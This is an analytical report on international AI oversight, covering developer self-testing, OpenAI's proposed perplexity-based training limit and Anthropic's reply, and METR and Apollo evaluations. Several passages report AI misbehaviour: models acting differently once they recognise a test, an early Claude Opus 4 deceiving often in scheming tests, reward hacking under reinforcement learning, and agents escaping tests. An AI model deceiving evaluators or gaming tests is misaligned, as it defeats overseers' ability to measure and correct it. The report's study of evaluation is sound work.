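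The letter's publication was also political. Downing Street says Burnham asked the institute to publish it that afternoon. The letter was dated the day before his appearance in parliament, and his office put it online ten minutes after its own statement about the guardrails. The institute has always been close to ministers. In one speech in February 2025, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle renamed it, set out what it should and should not study, and insisted that its staff were scientists and not politicians. According to the AI Security Institute, its chief technology officer has also served as the prime minister's adviser on AI.

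The letter also departed from the institute's usual caution about policy. The institute presented the results of its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, as data for decision-makers and avoided policy recommendations, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The *Trends Report* found that safeguards were improving, although the institute could still get around those of every system it tested.

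But the most likely explanation is that the institute already believed the warning, rather than inventing it to suit Burnham, and that the government chose when to publicise it. In May 2026, two months before Burnham took office, the institute published a report on how human oversight of AI could deteriorate as models improve. In their letter, the directors also emphasised their uncertainty and listed reasons they could be wrong, which would be odd if they had written it only to support a policy.

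The institute may still have had influence earlier. Burnham said in September that warnings from people who knew about AI had made him think again, and the institute may have been among them. Private briefings could have shaped the guardrails without leaving a public record. Developers could also have shaped them. Burnham spoke to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis, the day before the directors signed the letter. As IBTimes UK notes, Amodei had called for independent evaluators in an essay that month. The third guardrail would probably have read much the same without the letter, because the idea of independent checks was already common among the people Burnham was consulting.

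### The standards and the Miami summit

The institute's influence should be easier to see in the technical standards it has promised to publish before G20 leaders meet in Miami later in December 2026. The standards are meant to cover monitoring of frontier models, openness about automated research, and risk management. The guardrails are too general for an inspector to apply, and the standards could specify details such as which incidents a developer must report and what independent experts may see.

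The government and its institute have described the standards differently. Downing Street calls them "new international standards for discussion", whereas the directors' letter, in Inc. Russia's summary, refers to draft voluntary standards for the industry. In October the institute said it would work with developers on good practice that could "later inform formal technical standards". Developers may therefore help write the rules that experts would use to check developers. Chemical companies similarly helped produce workable inspections in the 1980s, but they had to prepare for a binding treaty. AI companies working on a voluntary standard have less reason to accept a demanding one.

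Companies have found it easier to support general principles. On 4 December King Charles presented the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace to executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes a request that developers and users of AI share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The principles have industry backing but are not meant to shape regulation. If the compact is equally general, companies could endorse it without letting anyone check their models.

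The United States may object most to the guardrail on independent experts. Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that Washington planned to press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Britain could try to avoid this objection by giving the job to existing institutes, including the American one. That would require fewer new institutions, but governments would then be checking companies that they often want to succeed.

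According to a Politico analysis retold in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, few people know what form the compact will take, and Burnham is likely to avoid any major step in Miami and begin private talks instead. A senior figure familiar with the British discussions called the approach almost a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition could agree on standards without the United States or China, but most frontier developers are there, and the coalition's experts would still need permission to examine their models.

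## Developers' own measurements and the proposed perplexity limit

Developers do not need permission to examine their own models. They can test a model during training, switch off its safeguards and compare it with versions that outsiders never see. They therefore produce much of the evidence on frontier models and choose how to gather it.

### How a developer tests its own model

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes the usual procedure in a technical report. A developer publishes a safety framework that lists in advance the abilities it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards, such as helping people with only basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. The developer may also state when it will test for these abilities and how the results will affect its decisions. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul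 in 2024. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, points out that promises to act when a model crosses a threshold depend on accurate tests, and it thinks capability tests are not on track to play that role.

In one test the Forum describes, novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. Suppose 10 of 20 novices succeed with the model, compared with 6 of 20 without it. The model seems to have raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, but with groups this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about minus 10 to plus 50 points. A developer with a cut-off of 25 points could truthfully report no statistically significant effect, even though the real effect could be twice the cut-off. With ten times as many people and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 11 and 29 points. That would show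 that the model helps, but not whether the effect exceeds the cut-off.

The choice of tasks also matters. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) describes how the non-profit METR estimates the length of the programming jobs a model can complete. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few that could show its limits. A developer using the same tasks could not tell whether the model was above or below a 20-hour cut-off. Harder tasks would help, but the developer would choose them.

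Some models also notice that they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to reasoning about the test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests made these models look worse than they were, which is the opposite of what most people would have expected. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests could help to rank models even when they got the level of misbehaviour wrong, but a threshold depends on that level.

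A developer must also decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, noted that Anthropic had internal techniques for getting answers that the model would normally refuse to give. The British institute seemed to have tested the model without them. The post argued that users with more time and newer techniques might well find dangerous abilities that such a test had missed. Developers can do this work better than outsiders, but a model looks safer when its developer puts less effort into the work.

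### What developers publish

Two studies from 2025 indicate how much developers leave out, although neither covers only tests for dangerous abilities. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and effects on users. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before, though some of the fall may be due to new and harder questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

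The other study, *The Leaderboard Illusion* by Singh and colleagues, examined about two million votes in Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two unnamed models. It covered 243 models from 42 providers. Meta privately tested 27 versions on the site before releasing Llama 4, and providers could choose which scores to make public. The organisation that runs the leaderboard disputed some of the study's findings. But choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if none of them is falsified. If 27 equally good versions each had a typical measurement error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Similarly, a developer testing for danger could understate it by running several versions of a test and publishing only the lowest score.

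Shared testing methods would leave less room for such choices, because a missing or undersized trial would be easy to notice. The Frontier Model Forum is an obvious body to write them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members know which tests are practical, and as competitors they have some reason to object if a method makes one of them look better than it should.

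The developers also share interests. None of them gains from a test so demanding that every frontier model fails it. By contrast, the ozone treaty's technology panel included firms that sold substitutes and wanted a fast phase-out. Under the practice the Forum describes, each developer still writes its own framework, so a common method would not produce a common limit. The Transparency Index scored five Forum members, and all five ranked in the middle. The Index suggests that these companies disclose enough to avoid embarrassment but have little reason to lead.

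### The proposal for a common limit

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that developers could share. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that a model's abilities come mainly from learning to predict text in pretraining. Later training, such as reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good results), draws those abilities out. Standard tests go out of date as models improve, but OpenAI has tracked progress for years by measuring its models' error in predicting text.

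Pachocki considers the matter urgent because AI may soon improve pretraining itself. OpenAI's models went quite suddenly from struggling with open mathematics problems to solving them, and he thinks a similar run of discoveries in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. He doubts that research on monitoring AI would keep up. He therefore argues that developers should agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross the first until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone might be a successor to the tools that monitor a model by reading its written reasoning.

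PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that the proposal also does not settle what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it. If a clause banned models above X unless the developer had shown Y, Pachocki's proposal would supply perplexity as the unit for X and one example of Y.

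### How to calculate log-perplexity

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which may be words or parts of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average negative log probability that a model gives the right token. Researchers often use the average itself, which they call pretraining loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

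Suppose two firms test their models on the passage "The panel reported yesterday". Firm A's model treats each word as one token, while Firm B's splits the two longer words. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Text | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| panel | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| reported | 0.4 | 0.5 for "report", 0.8 for "ed" |
| yesterday | 0.8 | 0.8 for "yester", 1.0 for "day" |
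| Probability of the whole passage | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Log-perplexity | 3.22 ÷ 4 = 0.80 | 3.22 ÷ 6 = 0.54 |

Both models give the passage a 4 per cent chance, so they predict it equally well. But Firm B divides the same total error by six tokens, while Firm A divides it by four, so Firm B gets a much lower figure. Under a limit of 0.70, Firm B would have to stop and Firm A could continue.

Dividing the error by the length of the text in bytes would avoid this problem. The passage has 28 one-byte characters and a total error of 4.64 in base-2 logarithms, so both firms would report 0.17 bits per byte. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested this unit for comparing laboratories, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The firms would still have to use the same text, because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others.

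### OpenAI's figures

In the table, the typical probability is the (geometric) average probability that each model gave to the right token, calculated from OpenAI's figures.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
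| Next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown, but OpenAI expects transformative abilities |

These small differences compound with each token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the model at 0.76 would typically give the correct text a probability about three million times as high as GPT-4 would.

The figures come from OpenAI's private code, which it holds back from training so that its models cannot memorise the answers. Because the code is private, outsiders cannot repeat the test. Pachocki chose these figures because OpenAI relies on them most, and he acknowledges that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of older models such as GPT-2. Thezvi also reports that the graph of OpenAI's results may not correct for a change in how OpenAI split text into tokens, starting with GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from the way the results were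 measured, which thezvi thinks is possible but unlikely.

Microsoft has made one direct comparison with OpenAI's models. OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test text, and Microsoft's model MAI-2 Base uses the same tokens as OpenAI's models. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test text a special case, so the comparison does not show that other developers could do the same.

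### The weaknesses Pachocki lists

Pachocki himself names four problems with the measure. One is that laboratories are hard to compare, although he thinks they could solve this if they were committed to openness.

Log-perplexity also does not correspond to any task that people care about. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value. This is a serious problem for a safety limit, since governments would want to know what danger begins at 0.70. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) offers some support for the idea of a threshold. It reports that models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss did about equally well on a range of tasks, and that on some tasks models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain value. But these models shared the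 same training text, tokens and basic design, which competing developers' models do not.

The measure also does not capture progress outside pretraining. A model can do far more when it reasons step by step before answering, but its log-perplexity stays the same.

The last problem is that nobody knows the lowest possible value. Some of any text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would score above zero. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same fall would remove only about a sixth. Pachocki expects that, near the floor, small improvements in the score will mean larger gains in intelligence. If he is right, equal steps between successive limits would allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

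### Kaplan's reply

Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve and a reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and says he wants to work with other laboratories on shared measures, but argues that a limit based on loss alone has serious drawbacks.

Kaplan's main evidence is a comparison of OpenAI's own figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* describes the comparison.

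| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but very different abilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but their scores rise from 130 to 133 and then 140.

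This does not refute Pachocki's claim that better pretraining leads to new abilities. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan agrees that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do. A safety limit, however, needs an upper bound. Pachocki had also asked for limits based on "other measurements", so Kaplan's evidence counts most strongly against a simpler proposal than the one OpenAI made.

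Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the measure by making their models look worse than they are, the reverse of the usual worry about gaming. For example, a firm could leave most code out of pretraining, measure the loss on code, and add the code in a later stage. It might not even need to cheat, since Pachocki himself writes that new methods can blur the line between stages of training. Regulators could take a low loss as proof that a model predicts well, but they could not tell from a high loss alone whether the developer could easily lower it.

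Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push developers towards more reinforcement learning. If the rewards have flaws, a model may learn to increase its score instead of doing what people want. IT之家 reports some evidence that this change would make models less safe. On Anthropic's automated measure of bad behaviour, where lower is better, its models scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, from the smallest pretrained model to the largest. A limit that kept pretrained models small might therefore keep them at the worse end of this range. But Kaplan cautions that the models also became better at recognising tests, so the larger ones may have behaved better only when they recognised that they were being tested.

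Lorica also reports Anthropic's point that laboratories could spend the pause finding better training methods. The first models they trained after the pause would then be much more capable than the last ones they trained before it. Such a pause would help only if monitoring research advanced more than training methods did.

### The measures Anthropic prefers

Kaplan would combine a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants auditors inside the laboratories and a delay before developers use a frontier model to help build the next one. His proposal would cover progress from reinforcement learning, which a loss limit would miss.

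The capability score also has problems. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that the index uses the same statistical method as many school examinations. It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of results, so it can place two models on one scale even if they took different tests. But the scale is reliable only if the tests are well linked. According to the notes *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version uses hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and few links connect them to the public ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public index. OpenAI and Anthropic each support their case with a private test.

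Benchmarks also favour tidy tasks with clear answers. Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that the tasks AI can handle in real research work are much shorter than benchmark trends suggest. If he is right, a capability score might trigger a limit well before a model could do the work that worried people. Naam used little evidence from Anthropic because the company had not released data of the same detail and quality.

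### How each firm would fare

Neither firm has clearly chosen a measure that would spare it from a limit. OpenAI would probably be among the first to reach a loss limit. One of its models has already reached 0.76, which would be 0.06 above a limit of 0.70, while Microsoft's MAI-2 Base would be about twice as far from it. But OpenAI could still improve its models by reinforcement learning and other later training, which thezvi credits with almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how close Anthropic is, because it measures loss on its own text and in its own units.

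A limit on capability scores would restrict reinforcement learning at both OpenAI and Anthropic, though it might affect Anthropic sooner. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments on LessWrong, finds that OpenAI's rate of improvement on the public index roughly doubled in 2024. Anthropic's rate did the same in late 2025 and is now higher than OpenAI's. A limit on how much AI speeds up research would also affect Anthropic, since METR found that the company is developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

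Familiarity could explain the disagreement better than self-interest. Pachocki's team has watched loss for years and saw mathematical ability emerge as it fell. Kaplan saw his company's models improve substantially while loss hardly moved. Each may sincerely trust the measure his own staff understand best. Negotiators would still need to watch the details, because small choices could favour one firm. For example, if the limit were measured on OpenAI's code, OpenAI's models might have lower perplexity than equally capable rivals because the style is familiar. OpenAI would then reach the limit first, so it might later have good technical and commercial reasons to ask for a different text.

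### What publication cost and what it was worth

The best argument for relying on developers here is that nobody else has the data. Anyone can calculate the loss of a pretrained model whose weights are public, but the leading American developers do not release theirs. Without OpenAI's post, outsiders could not have known how sharply the company's progress in pretraining sped up in 2026. OpenAI attributes the speedup mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and in smaller part to automation.

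Pachocki says the figures give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes such data as closely guarded trade secrets. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, praised OpenAI for releasing the figures, and thezvi accepts that the company made a real sacrifice. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, argues that the figures cannot be very sensitive if OpenAI was willing to publish them. The sacrifice was probably real but modest, because a rival learns how well OpenAI's models predict OpenAI's code but not how to build them. OpenAI also gained publicity and a chance to set the terms of the debate.

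A disclosure that works against a firm's interests is some evidence that the firm is sincere. It is weaker evidence that the firm has chosen the right measure, and it does not show that the firm would publish a figure that required it to stop training. OpenAI's figures describe models it had already built, and no limit applied to them.

Publication made it easier for others to check the argument. Kaplan could show that o3 and GPT-4o had almost the same loss only because OpenAI had released the numbers. Microsoft and Anthropic published their own figures within two weeks, roughly as the theory of voluntary disclosure predicts once one firm has shown that a result exists. Thezvi had expected securities rules to prevent Anthropic from publishing until 14 December.

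Agreement on a limit is much further away. When Pachocki made his proposal, The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no report of another developer accepting it, and Microsoft's support, as quoted by thezvi, was for sharing data. A treaty using the measure would need someone other than the developers to keep a test text secret, run each pretrained model on it, and confirm from training records that the developer had not held anything back for a later stage.

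## Outside evaluators who depend on developers for access

A few private organisations already examine unreleased models and confidential records at AI companies. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It started by measuring what agents can do on a computer, and now also studies whether they might do things nobody intended and whether anyone would notice. According to its *Updates*, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026. Its staff also spent three weeks on each company's internal monitoring systems and found new weaknesses in both.

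Apollo Research, a British group, tests whether models scheme, meaning they pursue a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. When Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, it could not read the model's full reasoning, where a plan to deceive someone would be easiest to spot. The next year, an early version of Claude Opus 4 deceived so often in Apollo's tests that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it. Anthropic published the advice and released a later version, but it could have ignored the advice and kept it secret.

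### Money and permission

METR relies mainly on donations. It has not accepted money from AI companies and turns down gifts from employees of frontier developers, though developers give it free use of their models for research as well as testing. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the British government's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. METR could probably survive losing any one donor, but it could not replace access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

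Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no shares in the firm they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Strictly, evaluators who need a developer's permission to see its models depend on it operationally.

That October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this as the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the other two levels don't need approval, but Anthropic can make narrowly defined redactions. Evaluators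 may criticise these redactions in public but may not reveal what was removed. Anthropic compared the arrangement, according to UA.News, to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, although bank inspectors work for a government and don't need the bank's permission.

The terms followed a dispute over who controls publication. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

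After autonomous agents disrupted the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the resulting report and removed non-public data, according to RBC-Ukraine. The researchers said the main findings stayed the same.

The companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion would stop people embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would make it harder to compare companies and leave an evaluator more dependent on one of them. METR said in February 2026 that its precautions include restricting information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename.

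Dependence on access does not seem to have stopped METR from criticizing developers. In May 2026 METR said that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. Anthropic gave METR more access later that year. This is only one case, and shutting out a well-known critic would have embarrassed the company. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has less protection. It has the lowest level of access, and Anthropic will consider giving it more after SecureBio reviews a chapter of the company's August risk report.

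### The assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI, which could cause dangerous abilities to appear suddenly. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included 15 interviews. METR's staff saw data on training methods and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for future ones.

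METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In the main measurement, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

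The result depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. One explanation is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier scores, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. METR also warns in its summary that the index favours tasks with easily checked answers. However, the analysis may have underestimated the acceleration if some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

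METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but this figure is much less certain because there is no version of Anthropic working without AI to compare against. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, since employees put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

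METR's staff do not seem to have found what they were looking for. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they had not expected a substantial acceleration.

METR also reviewed what Anthropic's August risk report had said about the acceleration. Anthropic had written that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

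Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic said it based the decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, and it had the internal data before METR did, so METR may have had less influence than the timing suggests.

### What readers can check after the redactions

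For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than it kept in the October arrangement for embedded evaluators. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that this evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers can examine the scores of released models and check whether METR's reasoning is coherent, but they can't repeat the tests on unreleased models, which matter a great deal. Thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise progressed at the old rate. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which excluded the newest internal models, was 1.7 times. If Anthropic releases those models, outsiders will be able to test some of this evidence.

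The forecast is harder to check because Anthropic redacted its analysis of whether limits on computing power, data or new methods would stop progress over the next 12 months. METR saw no sign that they would, but it lacked confidence in this conclusion, having changed its view several times as it received more detail. It also said that another expert could plausibly have interpreted much of the redacted evidence differently, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

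Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose statement ETV Bharat reproduces, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining what drove the acceleration would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" and would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He also called the information commercially sensitive.

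The safety argument is reasonable, since if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing a working method for it would be too. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and also had a commercial reason to keep the method secret. Readers cannot tell which redactions it would have made for safety alone. A second evaluator, chosen by someone other than Anthropic, could read the full version and say publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

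In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that a trusted evaluator is not enough. She notes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and doubts that standards can develop if people must rely on opaque judgements. Accountants can keep a client's records private because they agree on how to read them, but AI evaluators have no such agreement yet, so the reasons behind their findings matter more.

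### Findings from published figures

METR could show all its reasoning when it analysed the pretraining loss figures OpenAI published in November. It calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws predict the opposite, because each further reduction should be harder to achieve.

Anyone can take the values and dates from OpenAI's graph, fit a line to each period and compare the slopes. A critic could start the second period a few months earlier, or leave out a model, and see how much the ratio changes. A government that distrusts METR could have its own statisticians do the analysis. But none of them could check the loss values, because OpenAI measured loss on private code. The sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls is also compatible with a doubling of progress at Anthropic, because the two figures measure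 different quantities at different companies.

Readers who can see the assumptions behind an estimate can change them and recalculate, as an earlier METR calculation shows. In July 2026 METR estimated how much coding agents had raised the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. In one model, it assumed that coding had taken up half of their time before AI and that their code output had since grown eightfold. This gives an overall gain of 8 raised to the power of one half, or about 2.8 times. A reader who thinks coding took up only a quarter of their time can change the power to one quarter and get about 1.7. METR also assumed that the new code was as good as the old. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, METR's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

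Public data can also show that a result depends on the measure. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI ability around the time that developers introduced reasoning models, and found it in all but one. The exception was based on a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

Published figures can show how fast something changed, and rival governments can agree on the arithmetic. But someone has to see the developer's internal records to learn why it changed or whether the change is likely to continue. An agreement that needed only published figures could have developers report a fixed set of them, with inspectors checking a sample against the internal records.

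### Who chooses the evaluator

At present, developers choose their evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for independent reviews but does not specify how to carry them out.

The Anthropic bill that Politico published in October would not require evaluators to have a licence. New groups could enter the field easily, which is an advantage while so few can do the work. But if developers also chose and paid their evaluators, a firm could hire an inexperienced or friendly one and still say that an outsider had examined its model.

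Amodei's November proposals are stricter. They would leave testing to government agencies or licensed organisations and place evaluators inside the laboratories. A legal duty to undergo testing would make access depend less on developers' goodwill. Licensing would exclude plainly incompetent evaluators, but it would not settle who chooses among the licensed organisations or who pays them. In Gujarat, many auditors reported falsely despite the threat of losing their licences. Licensing would also give the issuing government some power over evaluators, which might concern other countries. If Cotra is right about the state of the science, the licensing authority would struggle to define a competent evaluation.

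More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation by companies. Such protection would directly address the fear of losing access, which neither a licence nor a promise of editorial freedom removes. It would also be hard to make reviews fully independent while letting developers choose their evaluators. In October, METR made narrower proposals, asking developers to permit private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. These changes would improve reports whoever chose the evaluator.

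Paying for evaluations may become the hardest problem. METR can refuse developers' money because donors fund it, but donations might not cover regular testing of every frontier model, and commercial evaluators such as Accenture's AI business depend on fees. Developers could pay into a common fund, with a public body assigning the evaluators and setting their fees. The industry would still provide the money, but no developer could reward a lenient evaluator with more work.

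No agreement between states yet appears to make a duty depend on such evaluators' findings. The White House accord is between the American government and companies. The EU comes closer, since its AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and METR already advises the European AI Office. Under the proposed Manchester Compact, independent experts would check developers' risk management, but who they would be is not yet settled. All the developers METR lists as past partners are American. If China joined an agreement that relied on private evaluators, its developers would have to give METR or a similar group access, or the American and Chinese governments would have to find evaluators to whom both would grant access.

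## What the texts of AI agreements and proposals take from assessments

Seven recent texts cover most of the ways governments, companies and researchers have tried to control AI across borders. The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty among them. The Seoul commitments of 2024 are promises AI companies made at a summit of governments, so they are not strictly an international agreement. In September 2026, 22 leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. Scientists followed in October with an open letter on containing AI.

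The other three texts are researchers' proposals. Scholefield and colleagues list provisions for a "conditional AI safety treaty". Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a moratorium on dangerous AI development. The longest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence.

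| Text | Technical basis | Who supplied it | Who would update it | Who would check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | A definition of AI | The OECD | The parties, by amendment | Each party, reporting to the others |
| Seoul commitments | Each firm's own danger thresholds | The firms | The firms | Mostly the firms |
| Call for Control | Cases of AI agents escaping tests | Developers | Perhaps a new institution | Perhaps a new institution |
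| Scientists' letter | The same kind of cases | Developers | A new international body | Not settled |
| Conditional treaty | The link between compute and capability | Published research | State-run institutes | State-run institutes and accredited auditors |
| Miotti and Wasil's draft | The link between compute and capability | Published research | The parties, at least once a year | A new international organisation |
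| Scher and colleagues' draft | Compute used by existing models | Mostly outside estimates | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | The technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors |

### What governments, firms and scientists have signed

Technical experts contributed most clearly to the Council of Europe's convention through its definition of an AI system, which follows, almost word for word, the one that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in November 2023. Using that definition let the negotiators avoid an argument about computer science. Each party must assess the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but can largely choose its own methods. The convention has no thresholds, so no party's duties would automatically change if an assessment body found that frontier models had become far more dangerous.

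The Seoul commitments go further in one respect. The companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below them. But each company sets its own thresholds, chooses the tests and interprets the results. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the Paris declaration contained none.

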